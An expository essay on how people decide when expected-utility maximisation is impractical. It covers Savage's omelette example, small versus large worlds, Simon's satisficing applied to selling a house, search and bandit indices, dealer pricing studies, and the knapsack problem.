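# Decisions too complicated for utility maximisation, and the strategies used instead

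## What maximising expected utility requires, and four ways a decision can fall short

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. A decision-maker lists the available options and works out what each would lead to in every relevant circumstance. She assigns each result a number for how good it would be, called its utility, and assigns each circumstance a probability. She then chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each result by its probability. Economists have used the theory to predict what people do, but its predictions are often poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats whether people should choose this way as a separate question.

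People cannot calculate expected utility for many decisions. Someone selling a house does not know which offers will come next month. Engineers planning a water supply may have no agreed probability of drought. People then use other rules, such as taking the first offer that is good enough or looking for a plan that does tolerably under every forecast. Whether these rules are alternatives to maximising expected utility or easier ways of approximating it depends on what the calculation requires, which a small kitchen problem can illustrate.

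### The omelette

The problem comes from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954). A cook takes over making an omelette, with five good eggs already in the bowl. A sixth, unbroken egg, which is either good or rotten, must be used in the omelette or wasted. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage calls the egg's two possible conditions "states", the cook's three options "acts", and what then happens to the cook a "consequence". An act assigns one consequence to each state.

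Savage left his table in words. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with a probability of 0.9 that the egg is good.

| Act | Egg good (0.9) | Egg rotten (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette: 100 | No omelette, five good eggs lost: 0 | 90 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 95 | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 75 | 93 |
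| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, good egg lost: 78 | Five-egg omelette: 80 | 78.2 |

The last column comes from the general formula

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × U(A, s)

where A is an act, s runs over the states, P(s) is the probability of a state and U(A, s) is the utility of what A leads to in that state. For the saucer this is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93, so the cook should use the saucer. The advice changes with the probability. On these utilities, breaking the egg straight into the bowl becomes best once the chance of a good egg passes 93.75%, and throwing it away becomes best if that chance drops below about 23%.

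Maximising expected utility requires knowing how large the gaps between the utilities of the consequences are, as well as how the consequences rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. If staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, staying dry with one is worth 5 and getting wet is worth 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has one of 4. If the three values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has one of 4.4. The zero point and the unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

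### What the axioms establish

One argument for maximising expected utility is that, over many independent repetitions of the same gamble, the average result is very likely to be close to the expected one. This is a good reason for a casino to do so, but it has much less force for the choice of a career or spouse, which a person makes a few times at most and under different conditions each time.

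The more influential answer goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 started from preferences between lotteries, meaning prospects whose outcomes have stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out a simple version of their conditions. Preferences must be complete, so that of any two lotteries the person prefers one or is indifferent. They must also be transitive, so that anyone who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R. A continuity condition (the "Archimedean" axiom) adds that if Q ranks between P and R, some gamble that yields either P or R is exactly as good as Q. This rules out results so terrible that even the smallest risk of them would be unacceptable. Independence requires that if P is at least as good as Q, a coin toss between P and some third lottery is at least as good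 as a coin toss between Q and that third lottery, and likewise for any other odds. Anyone who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them from preferences. Suppose the cook would rather bet on the egg being good than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize. By Savage's definition, the cook then considers a good egg more probable than heads. If there are enough comparisons of this sort and the cook's preferences obey Savage's axioms, those preferences fit exactly one set of probabilities and one utility function, apart from the choice of its zero and unit.

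Savage's theory requires a person to have preferences over every way of attaching consequences to states, including acts nobody could perform. The omelette example has six consequences and two states, which gives 36 possible acts, but the cook can perform only three. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelette whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. Luce and Suppes objected in 1965 that such constant acts are implausible, and later revisions have weakened the assumption without removing the difficulty.

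The theorem shows only that someone with orderly preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, which is less than people usually conclude from it. She may not have those probabilities and utilities in her head, since a different representation, in which she holds incoherent beliefs and does not maximise, can fit the same choices. Her probabilities may also be inaccurate. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, imagines a gambler called Alice who bets on roulette in a perfectly consistent way because she is feeling lucky. If her bets satisfy Savage's axioms, her probabilities are as acceptable by the theory's standard as anyone's, however badly they match the behaviour of the wheel, because the axioms secure only consistency. The theorem is also little help to someone who has not yet worked out which of two options she prefers, because it takes her preferences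 as its starting point.

### How fast the table grows

Savage's omelette problem fits into a table because the egg can only be good or rotten. A dozen such eggs have 2^12 = 4,096 possible states. In his decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz works out the general case with a robot that has beliefs and goals concerning 50 logically independent yes-or-no propositions, a number he calls absurdly small. Without further assumptions, the robot needs a probability for every complete combination of yes and no, not just for each proposition, because the probability that two propositions are both true does not follow from their separate probabilities. Warm weather, for example, makes it likelier both that the window is open and that there are people in the street. There are 2^50 = 1,125,899,906,842,624 of these combinations, or possible worlds, and the robot needs a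 utility for each as well.

Accounting for time makes the problem harder. If the world can be in any of 100 states at each moment, it has 100^10, or 10^20, possible histories over ten moments.

The table can be made smaller. If the robot cares about only 20 of the 50 propositions, it needs 2^20 utilities, about a million. If the value of each of the 20 adds to the value of the others, 40 numbers are enough. Probabilities can be simplified in similar ways when some propositions have no bearing on others. Each of these simplifications rests on an assumption about the world or the robot's values, and Schwarz reports that in practice even the standard set of them usually leaves too much to calculate.

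Computer scientists call a problem intractable when every known method for solving it takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, a method that takes n³ steps for n propositions handles 100 propositions in a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2^n steps needs about 13 days for 50 propositions and some 40 trillion years for 100. A faster machine would let the second method handle only a few more propositions. Maximising expected utility and updating one's probabilities on new evidence are both intractable in this sense, as general problems.

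### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage knew that his table could not include everything. He asked what the cook would do after a disaster with the rotten egg, and answered that the list of acts had been too short: "break into bowl" should become "break into bowl, and if that fails have toast", "break into bowl, and if that fails take the family to a restaurant", and so on. This turns a chain of decisions into a single choice of plan. The notes for LMU Munich's *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* add further details, such as what is in the fridge, which restaurants are open and whether a roommate is cranky.

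Savage summed up this way of thinking in the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first proverb would have a person choose, all at once, a detailed policy for the rest of her life that covered every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", because the task is nothing like anything a human being can do. He thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess this way. Instead, people confine their attention to a world small enough to plan for in full, and leave other decisions until they come up.

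Such a small world simplifies a larger one, and an outcome that is certain in the small world is usually a gamble in the larger one. In another of Savage's examples, a man named Jones has a thousand dollars and can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or go without a car. These are three certain outcomes in the small world, but in the larger one the convertible is worth having only if Jones gets to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and a sudden illness in the family would make him regret buying any car.

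This can distort the probabilities as well as the values. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer exactly as likely as a dull one, and that winning a convertible is worth 3 to him if the summer is sunny and 1 if it is dull. If the prize is a convertible, he will prefer to bet on sun. An observer who infers his probabilities from his bets, and treats the car as a prize of fixed value, will conclude by Savage's formula that Jones gives sun a probability of 3/(3+1), or 75%. Jones's choices can satisfy every axiom and still lead to the wrong probability. Savage thought people were unlikely to make this mistake, but he could find no usable test for when they had avoided it, a difficulty he called "ground for caution".

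The economist Ken Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, uses the two proverbs to define a small world as one where you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one where there are some bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, illustrate the difference with two manufacturers. One wants to use the least tin for a can holding 12 ounces of soup, and can prove that one design is best. The other makes flight control systems and cannot list all the conditions its aircraft will meet, so it is unclear what it would mean to call a design optimal.

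In his 2017 paper, Binmore also explains why the restriction should matter so much. On his reading, Savage's decision-maker begins with gut feelings rather than probabilities. She asks herself what she would believe after each possible course of future events. The answers will probably clash, so she adjusts them, giving more weight to those she trusts, until they are consistent. Only then can a single set of starting probabilities, a prior, summarise them. She can complete this adjustment only where she can survey every future in advance. If something happens that she had never considered, she has to redraw her list of states, and Savage's axioms include no rule for doing so.

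This goes somewhat beyond what Savage wrote. He scorned the idea of planning a whole life at once, but he believed that people carve small worlds out of large ones all the time, by judgement and with a good deal of agreement. Binmore treats some problems, such as scientific discovery and financial crises, as large however they are carved. Savage's text supports the warning better than it supports a ban. Still, he admitted that he could give no rule for choosing a small world, and without one a person can calculate correctly from the wrong table.

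### Four shortfalls

Maximising expected utility requires a complete list of acts and consequences, a probability for each state, a utility for each consequence, and enough time to do the calculation. A decision can fall short on any of these four requirements.

A decision may require too much computation. Chess is the clearest example, because the rules fix every legal move and nothing unforeseen can happen on the board. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Two perfect calculators who cared only about the result would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. Human players carry on because they cannot work out which of the three is true. Binmore remarks that a game is a small world almost by definition, whereas Savage put chess beyond our powers of planning. Both are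 right, because chess is small in principle but takes too long to search completely. Strictly, "intractable" describes problems that can grow, so it applies to chess on ever larger boards. On the ordinary board the calculation is finite, but too long to carry out. Much smaller calculations raise the same difficulty. Schwarz imagines an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anyone who knows basic arithmetic has all the information needed to find the answer, 181 and 457, but hardly anyone could do so in time.

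Probabilities may be missing or badly estimated. A missing probability is sometimes harmless. A cook who knows only that the sixth egg has somewhere between a 30% and a 90% chance of being good can still be sure, given the utilities above, that the saucer is best. A wrong probability can do more harm than a missing one. If the cook puts the chance at 95% when only 80% of such eggs are good, the bowl comes out ahead, by 95 to 94. At the true rate the bowl is worth 80 and the saucer 91, so a cook who relies on the calculation does 11 units worse on average than one who always uses a saucer.

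A decision-maker may fail to foresee some outcomes or options. Savage considered a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. He handled this by splitting the two states, egg good and egg rotten, into four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the culinary fact. This method works only for questions the cook has thought to ask. Adding a line to the table for "something else" does not supply a utility to write there. People can also overlook options, as when a walker follows the highway because she does not think of the path through the park.

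A person's values may be unsettled. The completeness axiom requires them to prefer one of any two options or find them equally good, but someone comparing two lives may do neither, even after thinking it over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an ascetic monk and a happy libertine, whose lives there may be no correct way to weigh against each other, and treats incomplete preferences as seemingly permissible for a rational person. The economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight both defended leaving some options uncompared. Without completeness, there may be no single utility function to average, even when the probabilities are good.

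*Rationality, decisions and large worlds* (Drechsler, 2012) gives a different list, of three types of uncertainty that do not fit Savage's small worlds: no unique probabilities over the states, no unique consequence for each act in each state, and an incomplete list of states. The first is a lack of probabilities, and the other two are failures of foresight. Because the list covers only uncertainty, it omits long calculations and unsettled values, either of which can prevent someone from maximising expected utility even if they are uncertain about nothing else. Real decisions often have more than one of these problems.

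### Choosing without the sum

None of this shows that expected utility gives the wrong answer in such cases. Schwarz takes expected utility to be only a criterion, meaning a standard for which choice is right, and not a procedure for reaching a choice. He supports this with an example in which someone can turn left, turn right, or sit down to calculate which is better. If left is worth 10, right is worth 8, and calculating first reduces the value of either by 1, then calculating and going left is worth 9, so going left at once has the highest expected utility. A perfect reasoner would do that, since she already knows everything that follows from her evidence. People don't, so they may need habits, plans and rules of thumb to arrive at the better act without calculating.

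In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, Savage imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with expected utility theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, and suspected that any attempt would end in paradox. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether a criterion that nobody can apply remains the standard for judging decisions.

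The rules that people use in place of the sum are mostly heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore some of the available information or skip part of the calculation. Always using the saucer is a heuristic, since the cook who follows it never considers how likely the egg is to be rotten. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made the founding argument for the study of such rules in 1955. He proposed replacing the all-knowing chooser of economic theory with one whose behaviour requires no more information or computing power than people and other living creatures actually have. His best-known rule is satisficing, which means taking an option that reaches a set level, called the aspiration level, instead of searching for the best one. He illustrated the idea with a person selling a house.

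## Selling a house: stopping at a good enough offer

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, imagines an owner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for a house. The owner considers any higher price satisfactory and any lower one unsatisfactory, and makes no finer distinctions. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner must answer each before hearing the next. The owner sells to the first buyer who offers at least $15,000.

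One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 would both satisfy this owner, although anyone would prefer $25,000. Simon had two replies. First, the owner may never have both offers at once, because the buyer offering $16,000 wants an answer today and a $25,000 offer may never come. Second, money beyond a certain point may matter so little to the owner that rating offers only as satisfactory or not comes close to the owner's real preferences. The second reply depends on the owner's tastes, but the first applies to anyone who meets options one at a time and has to decide when to stop.

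### The best acceptance price in a known market

Suppose that offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and that the owner learns nothing about the next offer from the current one. She pays $2,000 in advertising and upkeep for each offer she waits for, including the first. She cares only about money, and each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, so her expected utility is her expected proceeds. The figures are invented, like those in the omelette example.

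Economists call the lowest offer that a seller will accept her reservation price, written r here. Waiting for another offer is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement is larger than the cost. If the owner already has an offer of r, the next one beats it with probability (300 − r)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (300 − r)/2 on average. The expected improvement is the product of the two, and at the best reservation price it equals the cost of waiting:

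(300 − r)² / 200 = 2, so 300 − r = 20 and r = 280.

The level stays at 280 however many offers she has turned down, because she cannot recover the money she has spent on waiting and the next offer will come from the same range as the last.

An owner who holds out for r sells for (r + 300)/2 on average and waits for 100/(300 − r) offers on average.

| Lowest offer accepted | Average sale price | Average number of offers | Average net proceeds |
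|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (takes the first offer) | 250 | 1 | 248 |
| 250 | 275 | 2 | 271 |
| 280 | 290 | 5 | 280 |
| 295 | 297.5 | 20 | 257.5 |

An owner who holds out for 280 is following Simon's rule, since she takes the first offer that is good enough. She is also maximising expected utility, because no other way of responding to these offers brings in more on average. The owners who hold out for 250 and 295 follow the same rule but do worse because of the levels they chose. Aiming too high is the more expensive mistake here. Setting the level 15 too high costs an owner 22.5, while setting it 30 too low costs only 9.

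Simon himself derived the best acceptance price in an appendix to his paper. His seller can set a new acceptance price every day and is sure to sell by some final day. Simon worked backwards from that day and found that the best acceptance price on any earlier day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and acting optimally from then on. If the owner in the example has time for only five offers, she should accept no less than 269.6 on the first, 265.7 on the second, 259.5 on the third and 248 on the fourth, and take whatever the fifth buyer offers.

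These prices are easy to apply, because the owner only has to compare each offer with a number. But to calculate them she needs, in Simon's words, "virtually complete information" about the offers she might get on every later day. *The Home Selling Problem* (Merlo, Ortalo-Magné and Rust, 2013) solves a fuller version of the problem, in which a homeowner picks an asking price and revises it weekly, and a lower price attracts buyers more quickly. Its model was estimated from the complete transaction histories of 780 homes in England. Someone selling her only house rarely has comparable data.

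### When the seller does not know the market

An owner who does not know the range of offers can learn about it from the offers she gets, so each offer is both a price and evidence about what other offers might be. The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that the best rule for someone learning this way may be impossible to express as a lowest acceptable price.

Suppose, for example, that the owner thinks the market is either dull, in which case every buyer will offer 220, or lively, in which case half will offer 240 and half 300. As before, waiting for another offer costs 2. If the first buyer offers 220, she knows the market is dull and should accept, since waiting would only bring another 220. If the first buyer offers 240, she knows the market is lively and should wait for 300. That will take two more offers on average, leaving her with an average of 296 after the cost of waiting.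 She therefore accepts 220 but refuses 240, which a seller with a single acceptance level would never do.

Rothschild also found that, with a certain standard family of priors, the searcher should still have an acceptance level at every stage, but the level changes as she learns. Casner (2020), in *Learning while shopping*, tested this kind of search in the laboratory and found that people's acceptance levels (their reservation values) fell as they learned, as the theory predicts. This may explain why searchers sometimes go back to an option they have passed over. A searcher with a fixed level would never do so, because any offer she had rejected would still be below it.

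A seller with no prior can still follow a rule if she knows how many offers to expect. The rule comes from the "secretary problem", in which an employer interviews candidates in random order, can only rank them against each other, and cannot call anyone back. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of research on aspiration levels, describes the solution, which is to reject roughly the first 37% of candidates and then take the first one who is better than all of those. A house-seller expecting 20 offers would turn down the first seven and use the best of them as her aspiration level.

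The rule gives the best chance of getting the highest offer. This is an odd goal for a seller, who would be nearly as happy with the second highest. She may also have to take a poor final offer if the best one was among those she refused. Todd and Miller found in 1999 that a shorter search is better for goals such as a high average result.

### Several sources, and sources used more than once

The offers so far have come from one stream, but a seller may have several places to look, each with its own cost and prospects. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in 1979, picturing the sources as closed boxes with unknown prizes inside. The searcher pays to open each box and may keep only one prize, which can come from any box already opened. Weitzman used the same equation as before to give each box a reservation price, the value of a prize in hand at which the expected improvement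 from opening the box equals its cost. The searcher should open the boxes from highest to lowest reservation price and stop when the best prize found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

Surprisingly, the best source to try first can be the one with the lower average offer. Suppose the owner can pay a local agent 2 for one offer, which will fall between 200 and 300 as before. She can also pay 3 to advertise abroad, which has a 10% chance of bringing an offer of 320 and will otherwise bring one of 200. The foreign offer averages only 212, against 250 for the local one, but its reservation price is 290, because 0.1 × (320 − 290) = 3, and the local agent's is 280. She should advertise abroad first, since a success there would save her the local agent's fee. This order leaves her with 252.2 on average, only slightly more than the 252.05 she would get by starting with the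 local agent.

Weitzman's searcher opens each box once, but many options can be tried repeatedly. Suppose a developer puts one flat on the market every month and picks an estate agent for each. A sale this month counts as 1, and the value of a sale falls by 10% with each month's delay. A flat that does not sell in its month earns nothing. One agent is known to sell 90% of flats. A new agent is equally likely to sell every flat or none, and the developer will find out which after trying that agent for one month.

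For the next flat alone, the established agent is the better choice. If the developer always uses that agent, her sales are worth 9 in total. If she tries the new one, there is a 50% chance that she sells every flat from then on, which is worth 10, and a 50% chance that she loses a month and goes back to the established agent, which is worth 8.1. The average is 9.05, so she should try the new agent.

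Problems of this kind are called multi-armed bandits, after the one-armed bandit slot machine. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed how to solve them by calculating a single number for each option. This number, now called the Gittins index, is the steady reward that would make the decision-maker indifferent between taking that reward permanently and trying the uncertain option with the freedom to give it up later. The new agent's index is 10/11, or about 0.91, just above the established agent's 0.9. Gittins proved that always choosing the option with the highest index maximises the expected total of discounted rewards.

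The index saves a lot of work. If the developer has ten agents and each one's record can be in any of 100 states, there are 100^10, or 10^20, combinations of records to plan for. With the index, she can consider each agent separately and needs at most 1,000 index values, one for each state of each agent. But the theorem applies only if she uses one option at a time and what she learns about one tells her nothing about the others. Switching must also be free, and she must go on choosing indefinitely and discount later rewards at a constant rate. An option must not change while she isn't using it.

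Small changes to the problem can make the calculation intractable again. Artinger and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Gabaix and colleagues, in which participants paid to uncover information about the options before choosing one. With three options and one attribute each, an index like those of Gittins and Weitzman gives the best order of search. With eight options and nine attributes each, the full calculation was intractable. Participants behaved as if they looked only one step ahead, comparing the value of stopping now with the value of uncovering one more attribute and then stopping. They continued until no attribute was worth its cost. The figure of 280 for the house also came from a one-step comparison, which was exactly right there because the market never changed. In the larger problem, the one-step comparison is a heuristic.

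### Options that change while nobody attends to them

The condition that options stay the same while unused often fails. An estate agent who gets no work from the developer may lose interest or staff, and a patient nobody visits may recover or get worse. The mathematician Peter Whittle called such problems "restless bandits" in 1988. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis later proved that finding the best policy for them is computationally intractable in general, even if the decision-maker knows every probability.

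Whittle proposed a substitute in which the decision-maker receives an imaginary fee for every period she leaves an option alone. An option's Whittle index is the fee at which she would be indifferent between leaving it alone and attending to it. If she can attend to 100 options a week, she picks the 100 with the highest indices. The method requires that a higher fee never makes her want to attend to an option she would have left alone for a lower fee. Even then it does not always give the best policy, although Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss proved in 1990 that, under further conditions, the loss per option approaches zero as the number of options and the capacity to attend to them grow together. When options don't change while unused, the Whittle index equals the Gittins index used in the exact method.

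ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, has used it to decide whom to phone. ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening after a while. A call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but there are far too few workers to call everyone. It is best to call the women for whom a call would make the most difference, and they are not necessarily those least likely to listen.

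In 2022 Mate and colleagues published a seven-week field study of 23,003 women. One group received calls chosen by Whittle's index, another received calls in rotation, and a third received no such calls. Women in the index group had about 30% fewer drops in listening than those in the comparison groups. Calling in rotation achieved little, which suggests that the benefit came from choosing the right women rather than from the calls alone. The researchers did not know how different kinds of women were likely to respond to a call, so they estimated this from past listening records. Nobody has the computing power to find the best possible schedule, so the study could not show how close the index came to it.

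Listening to messages also doesn't necessarily make people healthier. Dasgupta and colleagues examined this in a 2025 follow-up and reported that calls scheduled by a restless-bandit model made women more likely to take iron or calcium supplements after giving birth and improved their understanding of important health topics.

### How people stop

Most people who sell a house or look for a job have never heard of these indices. The evidence suggests that they still use acceptance levels and adjust them to circumstances, though not always as the theory recommends.

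Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, gave people sets of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was a string of three or seven additions and subtractions, and its value was the answer. To follow the search as well as the final choice, they ran trials of up to 120 seconds in which participants could change their selection at any time. The selection that counted was the one held at a randomly chosen moment, so participants had reason to switch as soon as they found something better. Most worked through the options one by one, switched when they found a better one, and stopped once they had one that was good enough.

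The researchers also estimated the level that participants treated as good enough. With the short strings, it was 9.54 for 10 options, 11.18 for 20 and 15.54 for 40. With the long strings, it was lower, at 6.36, 9.95 and 10.84. Harder sums should lower the level, because each option takes more effort to inspect. In the house example, raising the cost of an offer from 2 to 8 lowers the best level from 280 to 260. But the standard theory doesn't explain why the level rises with the number of options when people can always return to an earlier one. A participant who has found an option worth 12 should inspect another only if doing so is worth the effort, and that doesn't depend on whether 5 or 35 remain.

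Standard models imply that a job-seeker in an unchanging labour market should hold out for the same wage throughout, but evidence from real labour markets suggests that people accept less the longer they look. *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (Brown, Flinn and Schotter, 2009) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants waited in real time for offers. The best reservation wage (the lowest wage worth accepting) stayed constant, but the participants' reservation wages still fell. Learning cannot easily explain this, since the environment was stable, and the researchers concluded that waiting became more unpleasant as time went on. If so, the participants may have been responding sensibly to a discomfort that the simple model leaves out.

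Used-car dealers offer evidence from outside the laboratory. A dealer who posts a price in effect sets an acceptance level and sells the car to the first customer willing to pay it. *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market* (Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2025) studied 628 German dealers and classified 97% of them as using an aspiration-level heuristic. An earlier version of the study, *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, followed two BMW models on a large online marketplace for 15 months. The researchers compared cars that matched on 27 attributes, including mileage to the nearest 10,000 kilometres, which left 16,356 cars whose price they could trace from the first day to the last. They also interviewed 55 dealers.

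The average dealer set the first price 46% of the way up from the cheapest matching car to the most expensive. Only about 12% of dealers started at or near the bottom of that range. Of the 628 dealers, 511 changed their prices, and 97% of the changes were reductions. These dealers waited 33 days on average before changing a price, and the average cut was 3.4%. The other 117 dealers kept one price for each car.

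This way of pricing can lead a dealer to offer identical cars at different prices, which the researchers call the "cheap twin paradox". If the two cars arrive a month apart, the earlier one may already have had its first price cut when the later one goes on sale at the full price. For 14% of the cars, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day. A seller who calculated one best price for that kind of car would have no obvious reason to charge two.

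However, falling prices do not prove that dealers avoid calculation. Simon's optimal seller also lowers her acceptance price as the final day approaches, and the homeowner in the model by Merlo and colleagues revises her asking price every week. The 97% figure also covers a broad category, which includes dealers who never change a price. The regular waiting times and the twins are better evidence that dealers follow a simple rule.

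Artinger and Gigerenzer report "first evidence" that the heuristic can earn more than the strategy in the economic model that best fits the market as a whole. In that model, sellers choose their prices at random within a range. This strategy is easier to beat than the best plan a dealer could work out from his own records. The listings also did not record sales, so the researchers had to treat a car's last posted price as a sign of what a buyer would pay.

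### Where the level comes from

One objection to Simon's rule is that the price that counts as "good enough" is arbitrary. The owner in the house example was right to hold out for 280 only because she knew the market and did the calculation. Without a model of the market, she might just as easily have picked 250 or 295.

Simon answered that the seller need not pick the right price at the start. She can set it quite high and adjust it as offers come in until someone meets it, "without ever making probability calculations". More generally, he suggested that people's aspiration level rises when they find satisfactory options easily and falls when they do not, a process known as aspiration adaptation. If good offers do not come, a persistent seller might look for new kinds of buyer before she lowers her price.

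The earlier example can test this reply. Suppose an owner who knows nothing about the market refuses anything below 310 at first and lowers her level by 10 after each refusal. Each offer still costs 2. The table compares her with an owner who always holds out for 280, and with one who knows the market and uses the best level for it.

| Range of offers | Net proceeds with the best level | Always holding out for 280 | Starting at 310 and lowering by 10 |
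|---|---|---|---|
| 180 to 280 | 260 | Never sells | 246.4 |
| 200 to 300 | 280 | 280 | 270.4 |
| 250 to 350 | 330 | 312.1 | 320.6 |

The falling level is never the best, but it stays within 14 of the best in all three markets. The fixed level of 280 is the best in the market the owner calculated it for, but does very badly in one where offers are only 20 lower. An owner should therefore calculate a fixed level if she is sure of her market, but has good reason to use a falling one if she is not.

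Adaptation makes the strategy less arbitrary, but the owner still has to choose a starting level, a step and a time to wait. If offers ran from 400 to 500, an owner who started at 310 would take the first one and net 448 on average, when she could have netted 480. Experience and competition can improve these choices. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that dealers cut their prices sooner where there were more people and more rival dealers nearby, which is sensible because a dealer in a busy area finds out sooner that a price is too high. This suggests that the dealers' numbers are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are the best available.

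Simon accepted that one can ask whether one procedure is more rational than another, and that answering usually requires a broader standard for judging both. In the table, that standard is expected proceeds, by which the owners are ranked. The owner could not have drawn up this table without knowing the three markets.

Aspiration levels can also help when the seller's own values make the decision difficult. She may care about the price, the date of the move and whether the buyer will keep the garden, but have no rate at which she would trade one for another. Simon allowed for a separate level for each concern, so an offer is satisfactory if it meets all of them. The economist Reinhard Selten developed this into a procedure in which people raise or lower one level at a time. The order reflects what matters most to them and may change as they search.

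Some evidence suggests that people choose this way even when little is at stake. Artinger and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe tracked people's eyes as they chose between familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate level for each attribute predicted their choices much more closely than one based on expected utility. The model's levels were fixed, so the result supports the use of separate levels but does not test whether people adapt them.

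## Filling a basket: many linked choices under one budget

The house-seller did not know which offers would come. Even a person who knows everything about her options may be unable to find the best combination, because there are too many. Suppose a shopper has a budget of 10 and can buy at most one of each of three items.

| Item | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 5 |
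| B | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |

Nothing here is uncertain, so the expected utility of a basket is the sum of the values in it. If the values were uncertain but still added up, the shopper could use each item's average value instead. An obvious shortcut is to buy items in order of value per unit of cost while the money lasts. She would buy A and have 4 left, too little for anything else, so her basket would be worth 30. But B and C together cost exactly 10 and are worth 48.

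This is a small case of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker wants the most valuable load that stays within a weight limit. The shortcut is a "greedy" rule, which takes whatever looks best at each step without looking ahead. It maximises utility when goods can be bought in any quantity, like flour or petrol. The shopper would then spend 6 on A and the other 4 on four-fifths of B, worth 49.2 in total. No other basket could be worth more, because each unit of money would buy the most value still available. When items must be bought whole, the rule can fail because it may leave her with money she cannot spend.

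### A guarantee of half the optimum

The greedy rule can do far worse than this. Suppose the budget is 1,000, one item costs 1 and is worth 2, and another costs 1,000 and is worth 1,000. The shopper buys the small item first and then can't afford the large one, so her basket is worth 2 instead of 1,000. She can prevent this by also finding the most valuable single item within her budget, and taking either that item or the greedy basket, whichever is worth more. The result is always worth at least half as much as the best basket.

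To see why, ignore any item that costs more than the whole budget, and let the shopper go down the list until she reaches the first item she cannot afford with the money left. Call the value of her purchases so far G and the value of that item V. If she could spend the remaining money on a fraction of that item, she would have the best basket of divisible goods, which is worth at least as much as any basket of whole items. The best basket of whole items is therefore worth at most G + V, so either G or V is at least half its value. The greedy basket is worth at least G, and the best single item is worth at least V.

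In the example, G is 30 and V is 24, so the improved rule still yields 30, or 62.5% of the optimum. In other cases the result is closer to half the optimum. Suppose a shopper has a budget of 10, one item costs 5.1 and is worth 5.2, and two others cost 5 and are worth 5 each. The rule gets her a value of 5.2, when buying the other two would have given her 10.

A proof of this kind is called an approximation guarantee. An algorithm named after the computer scientist Sartaj Sahni tries every set of k items as a starting point and fills the rest of the basket greedily each time. With k = 1 it solves the shopper's problem, because starting with B leaves 5, which is enough for C. Larger values of k give better guarantees but take longer.

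### Why the best basket is hard to find

With ten items there are 1,024 possible baskets, and every further item doubles the number. If the costs are small whole numbers, the shopper can avoid checking every basket by finding the best one for a budget of 1, then 2, and so on up to her actual budget. But each extra digit in her budget means ten times as many budgets to work through, and nobody has found a method that is fast for every list of costs and values.

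The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A polynomial-time method for filling knapsacks would also give us one for hundreds of other problems that have resisted decades of effort, such as planning the shortest delivery round. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no such method exists.

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, use the knapsack problem to argue that Savage's axioms demand too much of people. Their example has ten items and a weight limit of 265. The greedy rule gives a load worth 322, while the best load is worth 375 and contains only three items.

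They challenge the completeness axiom, which requires that a person can compare any two baskets. They put the number of comparisons for ten goods at up to 102,247,563, but that is the number of ways to rank ten items when ties are allowed. The 1,024 baskets form 523,776 pairs, and finding the best basket takes only 1,023 comparisons. A computer could easily do this for ten goods, but 40 goods form about a trillion baskets, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items.

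Bossaerts and colleagues argue that if a person's choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem, she must have solved it somehow, whether or not she was aware of calculating. This is their reply to economists, who often defend expected utility theory by saying that people only need to choose as if they had done the calculation.

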